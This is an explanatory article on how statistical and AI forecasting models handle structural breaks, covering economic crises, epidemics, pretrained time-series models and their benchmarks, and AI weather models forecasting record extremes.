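The financial crisis met some of the conditions. Risky mortgages and high borrowing were visible beforehand, but large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only later. Other causes were decisions that could have gone differently, such as letting the bank Lehman Brothers fail. Hendry and Mizon point out that adding a variable that explains the crisis in hindsight improves forecasts only if someone can forecast the shift in that variable.

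### Epidemics, lockdowns and flu searches

Epidemic trends change repeatedly as new variants arrive or people change their behaviour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups sent weekly forecasts to a shared US collection, whose organisers combined them into an ensemble. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, compared the ensemble with 27 individual models. About two thirds of those models beat a naive baseline. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate from April 2020 to October 2021.

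Forecasts of cases were less dependable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. The ensemble again did better than most single models, but forecasts were worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. This is close to the 48% coverage of the shop's one-step forecasts after the closure, though the causes may differ.

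One likely reason for the difference is that deaths follow infections by several weeks, so rising cases give forecasters of deaths some warning, while forecasters of cases have much less advance information. Combining models helps when their errors differ and partly cancel, but it can do little when all the models miss a change in the trend.

Lockdowns also disrupted forecasts of electricity demand. Zhao and colleagues report that well-calibrated demand models made errors several times their usual size as consumption patterns changed. This was a concept shift for models that predict demand from the weather and the calendar. With offices empty, demand on a cool Tuesday in April was no longer what it had been on similar days before.

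Google Flu Trends failed more slowly. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu in the United States from people's searches, ahead of the official count of visits to doctors. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure.

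Lazer and colleagues give two main reasons for the errors. Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so they could easily find terms that matched by chance or only because people searched for them more in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches, which could alter how often people typed the chosen terms. The first reason is a modelling mistake and the second is a break, and we can't tell from the record alone how much each contributed. One week's error helped to predict the next week's, so the system was missing usable information. Simple projections from official figures that were already weeks old were more accurate.

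### Breaks that people cause

A policy can also cause a break by changing what people expect. Suppose the shop runs a surprise discount once a month and sells 20 extra items on that day, because customers stock up while they can. A model fitted to these records would predict 20 extra sales a day if the shop made the discount permanent. But customers who can get the low price on any day have no reason to stock up, so most of the extra sales would disappear.

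Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationships in past economic data depend partly on the policy in force when people made their choices. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. If a government uses those relationships to choose a new policy, that policy may change them. More data from the old policy can't solve the problem, because it only shows how people behaved under that policy.

Legislation can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry give the example of Britain's Banking Act of 1984, which allowed banks to pay interest on accounts that customers could draw on at any time. The cost of holding money in these accounts suddenly fell, so people held more of it than the old relationship with prices and incomes implied.

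Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's aims and constraints, which they hoped would not change with policy. Such models may help with judging a policy, but they don't protect a forecast from location shifts. Hendry and Mizon note that these models' forecasts still return to a fixed long-run mean, and that almost none of the structural models in official use predicted the financial crisis.

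A published forecast can also change the outcome. If a trusted model predicted a financial crisis, governments would act, and if they succeeded, the forecast would look wrong. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry compare this with a driver who has the brakes repaired and then avoids an accident by making an emergency stop. The lack of an accident would be no reason to fault the garage.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its name in *Performative Prediction*. They ask what happens when a forecaster keeps retraining on data that the previous forecasts have influenced. Consider a navigation app that forecasts the number of cars on a road. Drivers avoid the road if the forecast is high, so that

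average number of cars = 150 − 0.5 × forecast

If the app forecasts 110, 95 cars come on average. It retrains and forecasts 95, and 102.5 cars come. The next figure is 98.75, and the process settles at 100, where the forecast produces the traffic it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. Now let drivers react more strongly:

average number of cars = 220 − 1.2 × forecast

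There is still a stable point at 100, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. A forecast of 110 brings 88 cars, a forecast of 88 brings 114.4, and a forecast of 114.4 brings 82.7. Each retraining fits the latest data correctly, but the forecasts get worse.

The difference between the two cases is whether people's reaction is smaller or larger than the change in the forecast. The general theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move per unit change in the model. The error measure must curve upwards by at least γ, so that there is a clear best model for any given data, and its slope must change by at most β per unit change in the data or the model. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable point if

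ε < γ/β

For the squared error of a single number, as in the traffic example, γ and β are equal, so a change in the forecast must change the traffic by less than that amount. The theorem assumes that people always react to a given model in the same way and that each round supplies enough data to find the best fit. A new bridge near the road would break the first assumption, and the app would have to start again from a forecast that is now wrong.

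A stable point has the lowest error for the data it produces, but a different forecast might have a lower error still, because it would lead to data that are easier to predict. For example, if high traffic forecasts sent drivers onto side roads in unpredictable numbers, an app that retrained in the usual way could settle on a forecast with larger errors than necessary, and it could not discover the better forecast from its own data.

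## Do large pretrained forecasting models cope better with change?

The shop's records contain no road closure before day 61, so a model fitted to them can't learn how one affects sales. A pretrained forecasting model can't foresee the closure either, but it might adjust faster because it was trained on a huge number of other series, many of which rose or fell suddenly.

### How they forecast an unseen series

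Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how it works. The program rescales the series to a standard level and spread and removes any strong straight-line trend. It then cuts the series into patches of 32 values and turns each patch into a token. The shop's 60 days would fill one patch and most of another. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, processes the tokens and returns the whole forecast at once. For each future step it gives nine quantiles, the values that the outcome should stay below with a probability of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The middle one is the forecast, and the outermost two form an 80% prediction interval.

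TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters. Its developers trained it on more than a trillion values from public collections, Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series.

Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai work in the same general way but produce their output differently. The original Chronos generates one token at a time, so its forecast is a rollout, and repeated runs show the range of possible outcomes. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, predicts several steps directly. Moirai returns a mixture of probability distributions.

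None of these models stores a long-run mean for the shop. They have to estimate the level of sales from the values in their input window, so their parameters would not pull the forecast back to 100 after the closure. They can still go wrong by giving the older values too much weight.

### What the benchmarks can show

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared six pretrained models with four classical methods on 30 public datasets. They fitted the classical methods to varying amounts of the training data, from 2% to all of it. On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the classical methods at every amount. On six others, a classical method needed at most 5% of the data to catch up, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%. The pretrained models did particularly well on short seasonal series. However, Jerome and Simon fitted two of the classical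 methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, to at most the latest 200 values, which may have made them less accurate on long series.

Prediction intervals also count in the models' favour. Adler and co-authors tested five pretrained models on six public datasets. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in these tests were consistently better calibrated than the baselines, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often the predicted outcomes occurred. Ebrahim and colleagues add that calibration in the same tests got worse as forecasts got longer.

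TimesFM-3's developers report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. Such rankings are hard to interpret because a model may have been trained on its test data, a problem called contamination. Meyer and co-authors, cited by Ebrahim and colleagues, examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 models and found that only about 6% appeared in none of the models' training data. Each model will have trained on only some of the other 94%, but even an overlap of 0.1% could change the measured percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

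Removing the test series from the training data doesn't always remove all information about them. Hyndman (2026) points out in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that different series respond to the same events, so a model trained on hotel bookings from 2020 has indirect information about restaurant sales that year. This matters especially for tests of how models cope with change, because the largest breaks, such as the pandemic, affected many series at once.

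### A break that the model can see

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided contamination by generating new series. They used nine artificial processes and four lengths of history, from 24 to 200 values, with 200 series for each combination. In one process, the level changed suddenly and lastingly 70% of the way through the history. The jump was ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the same ratio as in the shop's fall from 100 to 70. The break left about seven values after it in the shortest histories and 60 in the longest.

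TimesFM-3 forecast these series slightly better than the classical methods, and its intervals were much better. Its 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% of outcomes. The classical 80% intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% and were about twice as wide, because the classical methods treated the jump as ordinary variation. In further tests, TimesFM-3's advantage grew with the size of the break when compared with AutoARIMA, a program that automatically selects an autoregressive-type model.

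Across nine processes and four lengths, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. AutoARIMA's highest ratio was 2.22, or 1.62 without the series that had only two seasonal cycles. Four other pretrained models had highest ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so pretraining alone doesn't explain TimesFM-3's consistency.

Although the artificial series were new, the data used to train these models include other artificial series with level shifts, and TimesFM-3 may have learned from them how to respond to such breaks. That would be a benefit of broad training, but it would also mean that the result may not carry over to breaks of a less familiar shape.

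Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3's forecasts of 101 real macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the period covered by its documented training data. The model's average scaled error was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for AutoARIMA, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average, including a forecast that extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates far beyond what followed.

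### Does TS-Fault show that they are fragile?

The TS-Fault benchmark appears to contradict these results. Zhao and colleagues compared 21 models on six datasets covering energy, electricity demand and weather. Each model forecast 96 values from the previous 336, once with the true history and once with a damaged copy. The damage had five levels of severity and took four forms:

- a short disturbance in one series, with its timing distorted
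- a shared event to which related series respond at the wrong time or in the wrong direction
- a new trend, level and seasonal pattern, with readings missing around the change
- a faulty sensor whose errors spread to other series.

Zhao and colleagues placed the damage where it was likely to affect the forecast most. Short disturbances and mismatched responses raised the median squared error by at most 18% for any model, while the change of regime and the spreading sensor fault often raised it by thousands of percent.

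The benchmark's robustness ratio is the squared error with the damaged history divided by the squared error with the true one, averaged over the six datasets. A ratio of 1 means the damage made no difference. The last column below gives the average without the Electricity dataset.

| Model | Error, true history | Error, damaged history | Ratio | Ratio without Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 248 |
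| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 | 231 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 188 |
| Naive (repeats the last value) | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 110 |
| LSTM (an older neural network) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The three pretrained models had the worst ratios of all 21. Zhao and colleagues describe them as highly accurate but fragile. However, only TimesFM was near the top on undamaged data. It came second by squared error, while Chronos came eleventh and Moirai thirteenth.

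The main difficulty is that TS-Fault always scores forecasts against the undamaged future. Suppose the shop's latest records show sales of about 70. The right forecast is about 70 if a road has closed, but about 100 if the till has stopped recording some of the sales. TS-Fault always assumes the till is at fault, even when the damage imitates a lasting change of regime. A model that adjusts quickly to real changes therefore scores badly, while a program that forecast 100 every day regardless of its input would get a perfect ratio of 1.

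An LSTM passes its internal values through S-shaped functions, which level off for extreme inputs, so the LSTM's result may only mean that its output responded very little to the damage. A weak response helps if a sensor has failed, but the same model might also respond too little to a real change.

The naive forecast has no learned patterns and only repeats the last value, yet its squared error rose about a hundredfold because the damage had moved that value far from the truth. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models fail because they rely on patterns from training, such as regular cycles and smooth movements, but the naive result shows that errors of this size can arise without them.

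The ratio also exaggerates the differences between models. On the Electricity dataset, TimesFM's ratio was 2,090, about 24 times the naive forecast's 85, mainly because TimesFM's error on undamaged data was so small. With the damaged history, its error was only 1.25 times the naive forecast's. This one dataset raises TimesFM's average ratio from 248 to 555.

Part of the finding holds despite these objections. The pretrained models still have the three worst ratios when Electricity is excluded, and their errors on damaged histories were the largest in absolute terms, 18% to 28% above the naive forecast's. Broad training didn't protect them from a badly corrupted history. They may have done worse than the naive forecast because they continued the false trend, while the naive forecast only repeated the last false value. Continuing the new trend could have been right if it had been real.

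Zhao and colleagues also report that models with higher accuracy on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.544. Part of this correlation arises because they measure robustness relative to each model's clean error. When they examined the regime change and the spreading sensor fault separately, a model's rank on clean data was almost unrelated to its rank on damaged data. Accuracy on clean data is therefore a poor guide to performance under these faults, but these results don't show that accuracy causes fragility.

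TS-Fault rewards a model for ignoring a change in its input, while Ebrahim and colleagues' artificial break test rewards it for following one. Both results would make sense if pretrained models generally follow recent data closely, although the two tests used different versions of TimesFM. A user who can't tell a broken sensor from a real change would still not know whether to trust the forecast.

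### When traffic slows down

Motorway traffic can change from free flow to congestion within minutes. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Chronos and one of Moirai on congestion-prone roads in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They called a period a transition unless its speeds were all above 55 mph or all below 25 mph.

Forecasts an hour ahead in the Bay Area were off by about 3 mph on average overall, but by 11 mph during transitions. The models' 90% intervals contained only 55% to 72% of outcomes during transitions. Wang and colleagues explain that traffic near breakdown usually either keeps moving at around 65 mph or slows to about 15 mph. The models tended to give a single range centred between the two, at speeds that rarely last.

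A simple baseline, which looked up what had followed similar speeds at the same sensor, also had an average error of about 11 mph in Bay Area transitions. So the difficulty of predicting which way traffic will go is not specific to pretrained models.

The low coverage is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues sorted the periods by what actually happened, and even a well-calibrated forecast can have low coverage in a group chosen this way. Suppose a coach party visits the shop on a random 5% of days, and a 90% prediction interval contains the day's sales on 95% of ordinary days but never on coach days. Its coverage is zero on coach days but about 90% overall, as it should be.

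The same sorting applied to the historical baseline, but its intervals still contained 82% of outcomes in transitions, so better coverage was possible. However, the baseline's overall error in Los Angeles was 12.9 mph, against about 6 mph for the pretrained models. When Wang and colleagues mixed historical speeds into the models' forecasts, coverage in transitions rose to between 71% and 84%, but the intervals became roughly 50% to 80% wider.

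### Forecasts that lose the pattern

A model can also fail when the history shows how the series changes. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, generated a series that alternates between steady rises and steady falls, turning after a fixed number of steps. They gave 200 values with very little noise to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 and asked for the next 200. Both models continued the zigzag when the turns were close together, but TimesFM-2.5 began to get the pattern wrong when the series turned every 25 steps, and Chronos-2 when it turned every 50.

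With a turn every 50 steps, the history contains only three turns, which may be too few to establish the pattern. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this explanation from a difficulty with long intervals. They also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, partly because the forecasts for autoregressive series were nearly flat. That evidence is weaker, because the best forecast for such a series flattens out too, as the shop's rollout did on its way back to 100.

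Ebrahim and colleagues found the opposite error, in which models forecast a change that didn't happen. They generated series that grew and then levelled off near 200, and had the models forecast up to 48 steps ahead. By the last step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2, although the true level stayed the same. AutoARIMA and a forecast that repeated past values did much better. Over the first 12 steps, TimesFM-3 kept its usual advantage. The researchers couldn't establish the cause of the error.

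Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucinations of Time Series Foundation Models through Signal Subspace Analysis*, call a forecast a "hallucination" when its dynamics differ from those of the history. They link hallucinations to information about the history that fades as it passes through the network's layers. Strengthening the relevant internal signals reduced hallucinations and improved accuracy. The invented decline looks like a hallucination in this sense, although nobody has traced it to the same cause.

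The definition compares the forecast with past data, not with what happens next. A correct forecast of a coming break would also count as a hallucination, while a forecast of 100 for the shop on day 70 would not. Reducing hallucinations can keep a model's forecasts closer to past data, but it doesn't solve the problem of past data that no longer applies.

### Is a universal forecaster a category error?

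Dai and colleagues think the search for a universal forecasting model is misguided because it treats all time series as one kind of data, when they share only a format, a list of numbers in order of time. Photographs, by contrast, all follow the laws of optics, and words keep much of their meaning from one text to another. A sudden run of zeros in a battery's record means a disconnected sensor, but in a shop's sales it may only mean that the shop has closed for the night.

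They support this with a mathematical argument about transformations that preserve a series' meaning. For example, multiplying all values by a constant may leave the pattern of financial returns intact but make a healthy heart trace look diseased. They argue that with enough different fields, no transformation preserves meaning in all of them, so a model has no common structure to exploit. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs then grows exponentially with the length of the series.

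But a universal model could learn many structures and use the history to decide which applies, rather than rely on one that all fields share. Dai and colleagues answer that a short history such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fits more than one source, so the model will average the competing forecasts. This is a good objection for five values, but with several hundred, the noise and cycles often reveal the source. The worst-case result also covers every possible series, including those that never occur in practice.

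Dai and colleagues attribute the models' success on leaderboards to memorised data and to error measures that favour smooth forecasts. On newly generated series from nine quite different processes, TimesFM-3's error was typically within 1% of the best method's. Memorised values can't explain that result, though training on similar artificial series might.

They also argue that the category error makes pretrained models handle change badly. The shop's formula is a counterexample, since it describes only one shop and still fails after a road closure that the shop's history doesn't show.

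Their practical position is more moderate than the paper's title. They support large models for groups of related fields, such as traffic and energy demand, and accept that a universal model is useful when a new series has little history. When there is plenty of data, they expect a small model trained on the series itself to do better.

*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. Karaouli and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters on two years of electricity data from one household. Its average error was 4.28, compared with 4.49 for a 500-million-parameter TimesFM that they trained further on the same data. The difference is small and comes from a single household. Further training may also have been a poor way to use TimesFM, since Jerome and Simon found that it rarely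 helped other pretrained models. Karaouli and colleagues also report an error of 3.78 for TiRex, another pretrained model, with no further training and the same lengths of history and forecast. If the test periods match, TiRex was more accurate than the small network.

Hyndman, who helped develop the standard automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, has a practical objection. He thinks pretrained models change how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can replace many, but he doesn't think their developers have yet shown a general gain in accuracy. He cites a review by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that many papers compare pretrained models with badly implemented classical methods. Ebrahim and colleagues found an example in their own tests. On the same set of seasonal series, exponential smoothing had a scaled error of 2.41 in one software package and 1.04 in another.

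Hyndman also notes that benchmarks rarely report how well models withstand structural breaks. He advises organisations to test the models on their own data with a moving forecast origin. If the data include past breaks, the test can show how each model responded to them, though the next break may be different.

### Changes that somebody chooses

The damaged inputs described so far were meant to resemble accidental errors. Someone who can alter a forecasting model's input could instead choose a change that looks like ordinary noise but shifts the forecast as far as possible. Researchers test for this by searching for the most harmful change below a certain size.

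A simple average shows why the choice matters. Suppose each of five values is off by 1, up or down at random. The errors partly cancel and typically move the average by about 0.45, but if all five point the same way, they move it by 1. With 336 values, errors that all point the same way move the average about 18 times as far as random ones. A neural network's response to very small changes is usually close to a weighted sum of them, so a similar calculation applies. A model that copes well with random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate change of the same size.

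Zhao and colleagues left such changes out of TS-Fault because they consider them physically meaningless. That is reasonable for a benchmark of equipment faults, but not where someone gains from a wrong forecast. Jander and colleagues also warn that when many applications rely on the same few models, they share the same weaknesses. An input change that misleads one of these models could give many of its users wrong forecasts.

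## Can AI weather models forecast extremes they never saw?

Weather centres forecast with two kinds of model. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture one time step at a time. A learned model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. To forecast next week, it repeatedly uses its own output as the next input, a process called a rollout. Most learned models train on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The equations of physics apply to a storm of any strength, although physics-based models have to approximate small processes such as clouds. A learned model has only its training examples, so a storm stronger than any in the record is a good test of the difference between the two.

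### Removing the strongest storms

Such storms are too rare to supply many test cases, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made known storms unfamiliar to the model by deleting similar ones from its training data (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, a learned model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

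They prepared five training sets:

- the full data
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- a control set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms
- the data without strong storms in the western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic.

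The researchers trained five networks on each set, each from different random starting weights, for a total of 25. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that they treated as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. They ran each forecast from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere.

The networks trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The control networks did about as well, so having less data wasn't a problem. The networks trained without the strong storms made consistent errors. If a forecast started while the storm was weak, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day and then almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa. If it started when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the network forecast that it would weaken.

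Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how serious these forecast errors could be. Its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the full and control networks predicted that its pressure would drop below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would first weaken and that its pressure would then stay above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on those networks would have expected a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

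That forecaster would have seen no warning in the usual tests. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well.

Neural networks level off beyond their training range, but that doesn't fully explain this failure. The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics, so the networks could output such values. But those storms grow from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour. Low pressure therefore goes with different winds in the two kinds of storm, and examples from outside the tropics did not help the networks forecast tropical cyclones.

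Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for every test storm there, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without strong tropical storms anywhere.

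Something similar may explain a successful forecast of real weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that two learned models forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead. The rainfall was about twice the highest value in the training data for that region, but the data included similar events elsewhere. Global training data can therefore contain examples of events that would break a local record.

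Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones, that the inward push of the pressure difference balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the networks trained on the full data nor those trained without strong storms reproduced this balance. Yet the networks trained on the full data forecast the storms' strength much better. The other networks therefore more likely failed because they lacked examples of strong storms than because they broke the law, and adding the law to their training might not fix the problem.

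The experiment covers one older model and one type of storm. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because their training is similar, but have not repeated the test on those models.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real records instead of removing data. For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then looked for 2020 values beyond these and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring places.

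The study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, the learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all forecast horizons, and GraphCast and Fuxi also had smaller temperature errors at most horizons. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every horizon. The results for 2018 were similar.

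The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, as though they were held near the old extreme. They also predicted too few records. HRES tended to underestimate heat and wind records slightly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. The learned models are trained to minimise squared error, so they output an average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one possible outcome.

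Suppose the shop's rule still holds and its model is exactly right. On days when sales reach 115, the forecast from the evening before is 109.6 on average, which is 5.4 too low. On days with sales of 120, it is 7.2 too low on average. The error grows linearly with sales because very high sales are usually due in part to favourable noise, which the forecast leaves out. For the same reason, forecasts above 115 are only about a fifteenth as common as sales above 115.

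If the shop now adds random noise to each forecast to imitate one possible day, its forecasts will exceed 115 as often as sales do. But on days when sales reach 115, the forecasts will still average 109.6, because the added noise is unrelated to the real noise. The objection can therefore explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but not, by itself, why HRES came closer to the records that occurred. The gap between HRES and the learned models was also largest at short horizons, where there is the least uncertainty to average over.

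Choosing cases by their outcome can also favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

### When the forecasts are probabilities

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble statistically corrected for its past errors, since weather services usually make such corrections.

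| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast | Observed records for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The first column of figures covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the second covers forecasts three days ahead. The correction greatly reduced the number of records that the physics-based ensemble missed, so many of those misses came from errors that simple statistics could correct. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Three days ahead, FGN's score for records was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, GenCast's was 21% better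 and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better.

The ranking depends partly on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the data that ECMWF starts its forecasts from. Those data contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned models lost much of their advantage and did worse on some measures. The learned models did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

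Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to share the weakness of single forecasts, because both train on the same history. The 2022 results count against this for heat, and *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that learned models generally fail beyond past extremes. But Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, and they don't rule out difficulties with extrapolation. Their records were also local, and a temperature that breaks the record in London is common in hotter countries, so a global model may have many useful examples of it. Sun and colleagues had set a harder test by removing strong storms across the whole tropics from the training data.

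Single forecasts from AI weather models still have trouble with extreme heat at longer range. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compared six AI models with three physics-based systems at 10 to 15 days. The AI models did better on several standard measures, but they generally correctly predicted fewer cases of extreme heat than ECMWF's physics-based model, largely because many of them smoothed out temperature peaks.

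### Better paths, weaker winds

Tropical cyclones show the strengths and weaknesses of learned models most clearly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 of them in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, including 53 from 2025. They could compare position forecasts for 41 of the 2025 storms, because enough forecasts contained those storms. FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of these 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%.

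Both learned ensembles also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but they made those winds too weak. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds were within 10% of the reference value on average. The difference may be partly due to ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. FGN and GenCast were trained further on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, but their storms remained about as strong as those in ERA5.

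A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, and Sun and colleagues point out that those winds are not rare even when the storm is. A learned model can therefore forecast an exceptional storm's path even if it can't forecast the storm's strength. Learned models are also weak on rain. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that they did much better on extreme temperatures than on extreme rainfall, which depends on small-scale processes that ERA5 represents poorly.

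### Combining the two kinds of model

A hybrid model can use each method where it works best. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, in *Hybrid forecasting*, describe one that ECMWF built from its physics-based model, IFS, and its learned model, AIFS. AIFS is better at large weather patterns, but its single forecasts weaken small features and so misrepresent extremes. The hybrid runs the physics-based model and continually pulls its large patterns towards the learned forecast:

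rate of change = physics + (learned value − current value) / 12 hours

If the physics made no changes of its own, this pull would close 63% of a gap in 12 hours. According to training slides from ECMWF (2026), the pull acts on temperature and the rotation of the air, and only at wavelengths of about 1,900 km or more. The physics-based model computes everything smaller, including the core of a cyclone.

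Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, applied the method to whole ensembles and reported substantial gains in forecasting large-scale patterns. The design suits an exceptional storm within a familiar large-scale pattern. If that pattern is also unfamiliar, the hybrid could reproduce the learned model's error.

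Another method uses a learned global forecast to supply the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. For the July 2023 floods in North China, the review of extreme weather forecasts reports that the method extended useful predictions of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. The gain is large, but the evidence comes from only one event.

A third design puts learned parts inside the physical equations. *FAST-ML* (2026) forecasts cyclone strength this way. Its developers trained it only on North Atlantic storms and report consistent results on two eastern Pacific hurricanes. This again tests transfer to another ocean, not to storms stronger than those in training. Sun and colleagues caution that hybrid models do not automatically make up for missing examples.

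### Training on simulated extremes

Researchers can also try to supply the missing examples. Giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help if the data contain none, so Sun and colleagues suggest generating them with a physics-based model. Ordinary simulations would rarely produce such storms, so rare-event sampling runs many copies of the simulation, drops those that stay ordinary, duplicates those that are developing towards an extreme, and repeats the process. A fast learned model can help judge which copies are promising.

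In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm, Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They use a weather model that can calculate how each small change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, and adjust those conditions step by step towards a chosen result. After small changes, the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. How realistic this result is depends on the weather model.

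Sun and colleagues doubted in 2025 that a generative network could produce realistic extremes beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. StormGen's developers withheld the most extreme storms from the rainfall generator's training data, using a rule fixed in advance. Many of the storms it generated were longer and more intense than those left in the training data. But generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than forecasting when a real one will occur. Repeating the FourCastNet experiment with simulated storms in place of the deleted ones would directly test whether they help a model forecast extremes.

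### Running both side by side

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel. ECMWF already does this, and it upgraded both systems on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026). Its research plans still include physics-based and hybrid forecasting alongside fully learned systems, which it describes as "not yet operationally proven" on their own (ECMWF, 2026).

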